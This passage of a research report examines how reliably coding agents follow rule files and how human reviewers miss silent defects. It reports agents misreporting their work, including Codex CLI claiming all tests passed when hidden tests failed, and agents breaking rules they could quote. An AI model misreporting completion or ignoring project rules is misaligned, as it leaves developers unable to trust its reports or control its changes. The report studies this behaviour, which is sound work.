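The seven highest-scoring programs of the 312 were all among the ten that broke a rule, so a team that picked the best score would have picked one of those ten, and the score would not have revealed the violation. The low overall violation rate may not apply to other work, because this was a single machine-learning task, and its rules concerned data and appeared in the task instructions instead of a repository's rule file.

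### Changes that users do not see

Some differences between runs begin on a particular day because the system changed, even though the runs look identical to the developer. The provider may have replaced the model or altered the system prompt, or the tool may have updated itself overnight.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in the spring of 2026:

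- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. The tool displayed a notice, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it shipped an update meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool went on clearing it at every turn, so the agent worked without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The fix came on 10 April.
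- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and erratic decline. Anthropic says the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. It does not report any effect on compliance with rule files. Of the three changes, the lost reasoning seems the most likely to have affected compliance, since an agent that had worked out how a rule applied would have lost that conclusion at the next turn.

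Server faults can affect users even more unevenly. In August and September 2025, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to that model, and about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic explains that once a user's message was misrouted, later ones tended to go to the same wrong server, so one developer could get poor results all afternoon while a colleague with the same rule file noticed nothing.

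To tell whether a different result comes from a change in the setup or from chance, a team needs to know exactly what it ran. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) provides a good example. Its procedure recorded the exact model name, the repository version and a digital fingerprint of each rule file for every run. It also used fixed copies of Claude Code so that automatic updates could not alter the results. But Claude Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of the tool than the other models, so any comparison with them involves a change in both the model and the tool.

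A provider can change the build or routing behind a hosted model without changing its name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka specified the agent versions and model names, but this could still have happened during their tests. To check, they compared the first and second halves of their GLM-5.3 runs, and the average scores matched to four decimal places. When the two versions being compared are both still available, it is safer to alternate between them, so that any change on the server affects both equally.

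### A test of one AGENTS.md file

A small experiment published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, shows how misleading a single run can be. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, made two identical copies of a real extension for the VS Code editor and added a twelve-line AGENTS.md to one of them. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent then did two separate tasks in each copy, adding a small utility function and registering a new command across two files.

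In a first trial, with one run per condition, the copy with AGENTS.md looked clearly worse on the second task, where the agent took 44% longer and cost 41% more for the same result. Griffiths then ran every condition five times, and the medians favored the copy with AGENTS.md. With the file, the agent was 27% faster on the first task and produced 26% smaller diffs. On the second task the advantage was 9% to 10%.

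The individual runs also differed on the second task. Without the file, two of the five runs lost time finding their way around the project again or ran a production build that nobody had requested. None of the five runs with the file had either problem. This is weak evidence that the file helped. If the file had no effect and two of the ten runs would have had one of these problems anyway, both would fall in the group without the file 22% of the time.

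The experiment measured time, cost and the size of the change, but not the compliance rate. No run in either copy edited the project's protected installation script or its build configuration, so this can't be attributed to the file.

### What a series of clean runs can show

Suppose a rule held in all of five runs. If the agent breaks it with probability $p$ in each run, independently, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

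$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that breaks a rule almost half the time could still follow it in five straight runs. The true failure rate may be far lower, but five runs are too few to show that. For more than about ten clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs closely approximates the upper bound on that rate.

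In the flight-delay experiment, Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash broke the data rules in 9.6% of its runs. At that rate, a developer who ran it five times would have a 60% chance of seeing no violations, and one who ran it 30 times would have a 5% chance.

A violation is more informative than a clean run because a single one proves that the agent can break the rule. If the agent breaks a rule in a fifth of runs, five runs will include at least one violation 67% of the time. A short series is therefore a reasonable way to find unreliable rules, but a series with no violations is poor evidence that a rule is reliable.

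The bound is also valid only if the failure rate stays the same throughout the series. If the tool updates itself halfway through, the result mixes two rates. And 30 runs of one task are weak evidence about another task, where the agent will read different files and the rule may be harder to apply.

Comparing two versions of a rule takes many more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for the sample size needed on each side, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference. For a rule that an agent either follows or breaks, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the compliance rate. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% compliance would take about 200 runs of each version. About ten runs of each would normally be enough to detect an improvement from 20% to 90%.

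## What makes a rule more or less likely to be followed?

The task seems to affect compliance more than the layout of the rule file does. In a large controlled experiment, Claude Code followed one simple rule in 84.4% of functions when building a small button, but in 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. Lengthening the file, moving the rule or adding a contradictory rule had no detectable effect. The reasons for the variation are less clear. Researchers have shown, mostly outside coding, that models drop instructions when given many at once or when a conversation runs long. Other common explanations, such as training that rewards finishing the task, are still conjecture.

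### An experiment with one trivial rule

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (Damon McMillan, May 2026) tested a single rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The rule required the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. The reason given in the configuration file was that an internal audit system needed the comment.

McMillan deliberately chose a trivial rule. An agent can hardly misunderstand it, it applies to almost any coding task, and a script can check it in every function. It also requires a comment that no agent adds by habit. In the sessions without a rule file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so every such comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

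The main part of the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small template for web applications. Each session started from one prompt and ran without further input from a person. McMillan varied four features of the rule files, with 50 sessions for each combination he tested:

| Feature | Versions | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
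| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two nested CLAUDE.md files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was large enough to distinguish from chance. For length and contradiction, the data favor "no effect" over an effect by a factor of roughly ten to twenty. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker. It rules out effects above about six percentage points, but nested files, for example, could still cause a smaller loss.

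The contradictory rule, which prohibited comments in function bodies unless they were documentation, was in AGENTS.md. McMillan imported that file into CLAUDE.md so that the agent would receive both rules. The agent added the marker just as often as before. However, this was only one pair of rules, and the marker rule was precise and contained the word "MUST". The agent might have followed a vaguer rule less often.

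### Differences between tasks

Compliance varied much more between the five tasks, again with Sonnet 4.6:

| Task | Functions per session | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Build a button component | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |
| Refactor the sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

The sidebar task scored 26 points below the dashboard task, although both produced a similar number of functions. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code. This difference could explain the gap, but the two tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan doesn't claim that modifying code is harder in general.

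A rate per function can also give a misleading impression of whole sessions. At 72.7% per function, a developer might expect most login systems to be nearly right. But if the 16 functions were independent, the chance that all of them had the marker would be

$$0.727^{16} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. Failures cluster in practice, so the true figure differs. After the first omission in a session, for instance, compliance was 55%, compared with 63% across all functions.

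McMillan's counts imply that at most 2% or so of sessions on the three larger tasks followed the rule throughout, even though most functions followed it. Of the 1,150 sessions in the main part of the study that had the rule, 394 had no omissions. So few functions failed on the two small tasks that at least 378 of those 394 sessions must have been on them. That leaves at most 16 fully compliant sessions out of 690 on the larger tasks.

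### Decline within a session

On average, each further function in a session had about 5.6% lower odds of compliance than the one before. The odds are the probability of following the rule divided by the probability of breaking it, so a 5.6% fall in odds is not a fall of 5.6 percentage points. If an agent starts at 80%, its odds are 4 to 1. Fifteen functions later, with a constant decline, they would be

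$$4 \times 0.944^{15} \approx 1.69$$

which corresponds to a probability of $1.69/2.69$, or about 63%.

The real decline varied by task and by kind of code. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function on the dashboard task and 4.5% on the sidebar task, while the login task showed no detectable overall decline. On the dashboard task, compliance in component files (reusable pieces of the interface) was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that. On the login task, the same three figures were 90%, 55% and 84%. Compliance stayed high throughout in files that defined pages and layouts.

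In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, too early for session length to explain it. McMillan suggests there may be two processes, an early failure to pick up the rule and a later drift away from it, but his data can't separate them.

He noticed the decline only while analysing the results, so it needs confirmation from a study designed to test it. The change was in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase.

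Absolute compliance rates varied with the codebase and the model. With the same rule file, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions in the template and 56.7% in the larger codebase, while Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% in the template. Opus 4.7 complied in 82.0%, but it also ran in a newer version of Claude Code that gave it extra reasoning by default. In 38 of its 150 sessions, Opus 4.7 responded with a question instead of code. These figures are weak evidence about current models, or about rules that require judgment, such as deciding what counts as business logic.

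### Many instructions at once

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number of instructions rises. The best-known evidence is IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words, each counted as one instruction. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500.

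As the number of instructions grew, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost flawless up to a certain point and then got worse quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 got steadily worse, and GPT-4o's performance fell steeply from the start. With long lists, most errors were omissions. These models are all more than a year old, so newer ones may handle longer lists.

Some of the decline comes from instructions that are hard to follow together. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that tension between them was an important factor. For example, a rule to keep functions short makes it harder to follow a rule to handle every error inside the function, even though both are reasonable.

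*AGENTIF* (2025) comes closer to agents' working conditions because it uses prompts from real agent applications. Performance generally fell as the prompts got longer or contained more constraints. Kutomanov reports that even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the prompts. Each prompt contains many constraints and counts as failed if the model misses one, just as one unmarked function is enough to spoil a session in McMillan's experiment, so the result doesn't mean that models ignore 70% of their rules.

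These results seem to conflict with McMillan's finding that a 500-line file did no worse than a 25-line one. The most likely explanation is that most rules in a file don't apply to a given task. An agent writing a button doesn't need the rules about deployment or database changes, whereas every word on an IFScale list must go into the same report. McMillan also checked only the marker, so the longer files could have reduced compliance with other rules without affecting his figures. The number of rules that apply at the same time may matter more than the length of the file. This is conjecture, because neither McMillan nor the benchmarks tested it in coding agents.

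### Long conversations and compaction

Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even when the instructions don't change. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to follow constraints taken from real conversations over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several.

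An earlier test, MMMT-IF, suggests that this happens partly because models have trouble finding instructions scattered through a long text. Models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns and received requirements about the form of their answers along the way, such as a maximum sentence length. The share of requirements they met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. When the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, the share rose by 22 percentage points on average, so the models could meet many of the requirements they had missed.

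A coding session also produces a long prompt, though mostly from file contents and command output. The decline in McMillan's sessions may have the same cause. But prompt length, the kind of function the agent was writing, and other factors all changed together during those sessions, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Position within a long input can also matter. Models answering questions about a set of documents do best when the relevant passage is at the beginning or end, and noticeably worse when it is in the middle. McMillan looked for the same pattern and didn't find it, but his 250-line file was only two or three thousand tokens long, and researchers usually observe the effect in much longer inputs. He also moved the rule only within the file, which stayed near the start of the prompt.

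Compaction can remove a rule from the prompt entirely, because the summary may leave it out. Suppose a developer begins a session by typing "Don't edit the generated client code". Two hours later, the summary records which endpoints the agent has changed and that the tests pass, but omits the ban. The agent may then edit the generated code because the prompt no longer includes the instruction not to.

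The example is invented, but Anthropic's documentation confirms that typed instructions can disappear this way. None of these studies measured compliance before and after compaction, so the size of the effect is unknown. Compaction might even help the model follow a rule in the root CLAUDE.md, because Claude Code reloads that file and the model gets a fresh copy in a shorter prompt, much as repeating the requirements helped in MMMT-IF.

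### Existing code that breaks the rule

Many developers suspect that agents imitate the code around them, even when it contradicts the rule file. This is plausible because a few hundred lines of existing code take up far more of the prompt than one sentence in CLAUDE.md.

McMillan's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Compliance was lowest on the task that changed existing functions, none of which had the marker. It was also 11 points lower in the larger codebase, where the agent had more unmarked code to read.

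The sidebar result has at least one other explanation. The marker goes on the first line of a function, which is where an agent starts when it writes a new one. When it changes an existing function, it may edit only a few lines in the middle. Adding the marker then takes a separate edit at the top, which the agent could miss whatever the surrounding code looked like.

Researchers could separate the two with a fairly simple experiment, giving agents the same refactoring task in two copies of a repository, one with the marker already in every function and one without. McMillan lists existing patterns among the factors that a follow-up study should vary.

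### Rules that conflict with the request

When the system prompt, the rule file and the developer's request conflict, models don't reliably follow the order of priority that vendors set. McMillan cites research in which models responded more to social cues, such as a claim of expertise, than to this formal order. Kutomanov summarises a test by Eliav that moved a list of up to 160 rules between the system prompt and the user's message. The change raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others.

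A recent experiment shows that coding agents can settle the same conflict between rules differently. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents three-step tasks in small web applications, with and without a 278-word rule file, and scored the results with hidden tests. One rule required idempotency keys, which are identifiers that stop a repeated request, such as a retried payment, from taking effect twice. Another required agents to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for the keys, so the two rules conflicted. Dhuri hadn't planned this conflict, and his hidden tests treated doing only what the task asked as correct.

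Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with DeepSeek followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rule file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although more than half of the hidden tests failed. Its own tests did pass, but it had built and tested a slightly different program from the one the task described.

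Whether Codex CLI did badly depends on what the developer wanted. It would have been the best of the four if judged only on following the rule about keys. Dhuri ran each combination once, and the 11 steps come from four repositories, where later steps build on earlier ones. So the experiment can't show how often Codex CLI would make the same choice again.

### Training that rewards finishing the task

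Another popular theory is that agents neglect rules because of how developers train them. If training rewards a model when its code passes the tests, a missing comment or a misplaced function doesn't reduce the reward. The model would learn to finish the task and treat everything else as optional.

This is conjecture, because none of these studies compared models that differ only in what their training rewarded. The simple version of the theory also fits the evidence poorly. McMillan's marker had no detectable effect on whether the tests passed, yet agents added it to most functions. Codex CLI put a rule ahead of what the task asked for. Training may well affect how much weight a model gives to rules, but it hasn't taught these models to ignore them.

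### Do rule files help agents complete tasks?

Some researchers have tested whether rule files improve an agent's results, which is a different question from compliance.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 Python tasks from 12 repositories where developers had written a rule file. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using four models. The agents solved 59.6% of the tasks without a rule file, 62.0% with the developers' file and 57.8% with a file the agent had generated. Neither kind of file produced results that differed statistically significantly from having none, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

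Generated files raised the cost by 23% on these tasks and by 20% on a second set from more popular repositories. Developers' files raised it by up to 19%. These figures come from the latest version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen and colleagues. One version of its abstract reports that rule files tend to reduce task success, and another reports no improvement.

The extra cost partly reflects compliance. With rule files, agents ran more tests, searched more files and used the project's own tools more often. They used the Python tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow these instructions, though they didn't calculate a compliance rate. This is consistent with McMillan's lower rates, because running `uv` once or twice in a session is much easier than adding a comment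 to every function.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. It attributes the failures to a lack of coding skill, not a lack of knowledge about the repository.

In a third study, *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that rules help but that their content hardly matters. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub and tested several selections in Claude Code with Opus 4.6, using 58 bug-fixing tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three earlier attempts. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, 63.8% with rules written by experts, and 63.8% with three files drawn at random. With rules for the wrong kind of project, such as web-interface rules for a Python task, it solved 58.6%.

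There is only thin evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view that any set of sensible instructions makes the model work more carefully. No single set of rules was significantly better than none, so they rely on all seven sets having beaten the 50.0% of tasks the agent solved without rules. But all seven comparisons use that same figure, and if it was low by chance, every set would look helpful. In their next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules, averaged over three rounds. Four of the seven sets scored below that.

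### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Zhang and colleagues also argue that prohibitions help while positive instructions do harm. They started with 18 rules and removed one at a time, using 35 tasks. Removing any of these seven rules changed the share of solved tasks by more than five percentage points:

| Rule | Change in solved tasks when removed |
|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | −20.0 points |
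| Do not install new dependencies | −8.6 points |
| Do not modify unrelated files | −5.7 points |
| Preserve backward compatibility | +8.6 points |
| Handle edge cases | +11.4 points |
| Read the existing test files | +14.3 points |
| Follow the existing code style | +14.3 points |

Most of this split comes from a handful of tasks. With 35 tasks, a change of 5.7 points is a difference of two tasks. Only the first result was statistically significant on its own, and it would not remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The other eleven rules, including two of the five prohibitions, made little difference. The benchmark may also favor the particular prohibitions tested, since it rewards a patch that fixes one bug and breaks nothing else.

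The experiment measured how many tasks agents solved, so it doesn't show that they obey prohibitions more reliably. An agent that followed "Handle edge cases" could have failed more tests because of the extra code it wrote.

In a 2026 study by Mittal on tasks outside coding, summarised by Kutomanov, models had to meet requirements about the form of an answer while solving a second problem. Compliance fell by up to 50% for requirements about the end of the answer but hardly changed for prohibitions. One possible reason is that a model can obey many prohibitions by doing nothing, whereas a positive instruction requires it to act at the right moment. If that's correct, rewording "Put business logic in `src/core`" as "Never put business logic outside `src/core`" would change little, because the agent has to do the same thing either way.

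### Agents that quote the rules they broke

In Tech Trenches' *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, an engineer describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 why it had broken a rule. His CLAUDE.md had three rules about types, which tell a program what kind of data a value holds. One of them banned TypeScript's catch-all type `any`. The agent ran into a type error involving three files. The engineer says correcting the type in each file would have taken a minute, but the agent instead added a cast, which treats a value as a different type without fixing the mismatch.

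When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted all three rules word for word and called its change a "direct violation of instructions". He concluded that the model knew the rules and chose not to follow them.

The quotation shows only that the agent had access to the rules when it answered, and it may have reread the file first. Claude Code normally loads the main CLAUDE.md at the start, so the rules were probably in the prompt during the edit too. If they were, that wasn't enough to make the agent follow them. Similarly, in the 112 sessions in McMillan's data where the agent explicitly acknowledged the marker rule, it still left the marker out of 28% of the functions, compared with 37% in the other sessions. Acknowledging the rule went with somewhat better compliance but didn't guarantee it.

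The agent's explanation is even weaker evidence of the cause. A model generates an explanation like any other text, from a prompt that now includes the developer's complaint and the offending code. An apology and an admission are likely whether the cast came from chance, a long prompt or similar casts elsewhere in the project. Tech Trenches also mentions a bug report in which Claude said that its "default mode always wins because it requires less cognitive effort", but nothing in the account shows that the model could observe its own effort.

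The engineer went back to the older Claude Opus 4.5 after two violations in one day. Two violations are too few to show that the newer model was worse, given how much results vary between identical runs.

He also cites an article claiming that Claude Code adds a note telling the model that the contents of CLAUDE.md "may or may not be relevant". The effect of this note would be easier to test. If it weakens the rules, the model should follow them more often when a developer provides them without it. Repeating the task from the same starting point with and without the note, enough times to rule out chance, would be better evidence of the cause than the agent's confession.

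## Why do reviewers miss deviations that nothing flags?

Reviewers usually check an agent's work, but often with checks that can't reveal the requirement it broke. In one recent experiment, programmers fixed only 39% of the defects that passed the automatic checks, and they were confident in most of the code where they had missed a defect. Reviewers also tend to pay less attention while an agent keeps succeeding, and they have more code to read than they used to. Knowing that an AI wrote the code may make them look at it longer, but there is no evidence yet that it helps them find more errors.

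### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each task, a brief listed all the requirements for one function, and the agent wrote the function straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before handing in their work, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

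The researchers controlled what the agent produced in each of the six tasks. Its code was correct in two, had a silent defect in two, and had an obvious defect in two. The silent defects broke a requirement but passed the checks. The obvious defects made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The silent defects closely resemble broken project rules, because the requirement was in writing, participants could reopen the brief at any time, and no test failed.

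Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (one further task had no usable result). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a colleague could have learned almost nothing about whether it was fixed by asking how sure they were. After that round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, but average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

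Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects, because participants who found one also had to spend time correcting the code and testing it again.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

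### Where the checking broke down

Few participants skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or questioning the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues used the recorded messages, tests and edits to work out where each of the 43 failures occurred:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
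| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The billing task shows why a generic check fails. The function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's code left out refunds too. If a member pays $50 and gets it back, the total should be zero, but the code returns $50.

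Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the defect, nor would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. Asking the agent to "check the code" relies on the agent to think of the right case. To find the defect, the participant had to try a charge with a matching refund or notice the error in the code.

Billing was still the easiest of the six tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
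|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats `HIIT` and `hiit` as different again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Build class attendance lists | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
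| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |

The defect in the last task was a single `<=` that should have been `<`. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Average confidence varied far less, from 3.83 to 4.50.

In interviews, one participant said that when the checks and test cases passed, they assumed the solution was correct. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tested this themselves, and saw the code fail. Professional developers may also rely on passing tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

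Participants did better in the second round, fixing 18 of 35 silent defects compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (91% and 92% of tasks), but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their tests also seemed better targeted, though the increase could be due to chance. They had just seen their first-round results, which may have taught them what kind of error to look for. Practice could also explain the improvement, since no comparison group worked without this feedback.

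A rule in a repository is probably harder to check than the requirements in the experiment. The participants had one short function and a brief that applied entirely to it. A pull request reviewer sees a diff, while the rule is in another file, among many rules that don't apply. If the diff adds business logic to a background script, nothing in the changed lines shows that such code belongs in `src/core`. The reviewer has to remember the rule and notice that it applies. Someone who knows the project well might do this immediately, but the experiment couldn't test that because the code was new to everyone.

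### Programming skill and experience with agents

Participants who rated themselves better at Python fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to an AI were not detectably better at finding its errors than those who rarely did.

The trend with skill is plausible but rests on small groups of 6, 23 and 7 people. The advanced group succeeded on eight of 14 tasks and the beginners on two of 12, so one different outcome would shift either group's rate by seven or eight percentage points. The study also did not focus on senior engineers. Participants were 19 to 35 years old, with an average age of 25, and were grouped by how they rated their own Python skills, not by years of professional work.

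Less experienced participants succeeded less often, but their confidence was not correspondingly lower. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that an agent lets people produce code they could not evaluate on their own. One participant accepted code after understanding its expected output but not all of its implementation.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a reliable automated system less closely than its remaining errors warrant. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern behind it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which described how automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need when the system fails.

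People become complacent about a new system when they check it carefully and find that it is nearly always right. Further checks seem to achieve little, so their attention moves to other work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that people also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. A participant in the 12 interviews that preceded the experiment described examining an AI's work at first and then leaving it alone once it was "doing a good job".

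Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias, which is deferring to a system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. A reviewer who skims a diff because the last twenty were fine is complacent. A reviewer who accepts the agent's statement that it followed all the project's conventions without checking shows automation bias.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one pull request out of 50, and checking that rule properly takes ten minutes. The reviewer then spends an average of 500 minutes, more than eight hours, for each violation found. That would be a waste for a rule about import order, but it could be worthwhile for a rule about who can read customer records. The danger is that the reviewer checks both rules less carefully because both have gone well so far.

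Silent deviations probably make reviewers more complacent. If a reviewer approves a faulty change and the application crashes, the reviewer learns to look harder. But a silent deviation that the reviewer misses looks like a correct change and adds to the agent's apparent record of success, so the reviewer's trust can grow even when the agent fails.

The experiment weakly suggests that visible failures restore attention only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9.1%), though that figure comes from only six people.

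The result deserves caution for other reasons too. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. That 40% corresponds to 14 fixed defects, but the counts for the two groups add up to only 13. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, the difference would no longer be statistically significant in a simple test on the number of tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

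### Does it help to know that an AI wrote the code?

If complacency is the problem, labelling code as AI-generated might help. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a comment marked one or two passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all the code, and some participants saw the same passages with the label while others saw them without it, so any difference in behaviour came from the label, not the code.

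The researchers measured fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Total fixation duration shows how long someone looked at a passage, and shorter saccades usually indicate closer, line-by-line reading.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more time, on one 25-line passage, but the label made hardly any difference to very short ones. The length of their eye jumps didn't change detectably. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they only spent longer on it.

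Saccade length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, and extra time could still be useful. Some participants sensibly went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether they matched. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

They also cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. That habit would make silent deviations harder to find, because they don't show up in the tests.

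A larger experiment found no effect of disclosure. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. The commit message said either that the author had used AI to help generate the code or that no AI was involved. The page also showed the author's job title, either Level 1 or Principal Engineer. The researchers assigned the disclosure and the job title at random, so the same code appeared under every combination.

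Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on reviewers' ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments they left. Reviewers rated identical code higher for quality, readability and security, and its author as more competent, when it appeared to come from a Principal Engineer. The differences were small, about 0.15 standard deviations for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence. Job title didn't affect the number of comments.

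Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure, which was one sentence in the commit message. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written responses about code with the disclosure mentioned AI, compared with seven of 236 about code without it. The engineers were also unusually familiar with AI, and 98% used it to write code themselves. Earlier studies did find that people judged AI-assisted work or its authors more harshly, though in one the effect came entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. The disclosure also described a person using a tool, so the result may not apply to a pull request that an agent prepared alone.

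The two experiments suggest that knowing code is AI-made can lengthen a review without making reviewers read the code more closely. Neither experiment measured how many faults reviewers found or gave them a rule file to apply. A label gives reviewers a reason to be careful but doesn't identify what to look for, which was the problem in most of the checks in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Job title may matter more than disclosure for agent-written code. Agents often work under a developer's account, so a pull request can show a senior engineer's name even if that engineer barely read the code. Reviewers have traditionally used the author's record to decide how closely to look. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with this problem in mind for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One developer said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny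 once reserved for an intern's.

### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers would struggle to give every change that much scrutiny because the number of changes has grown faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

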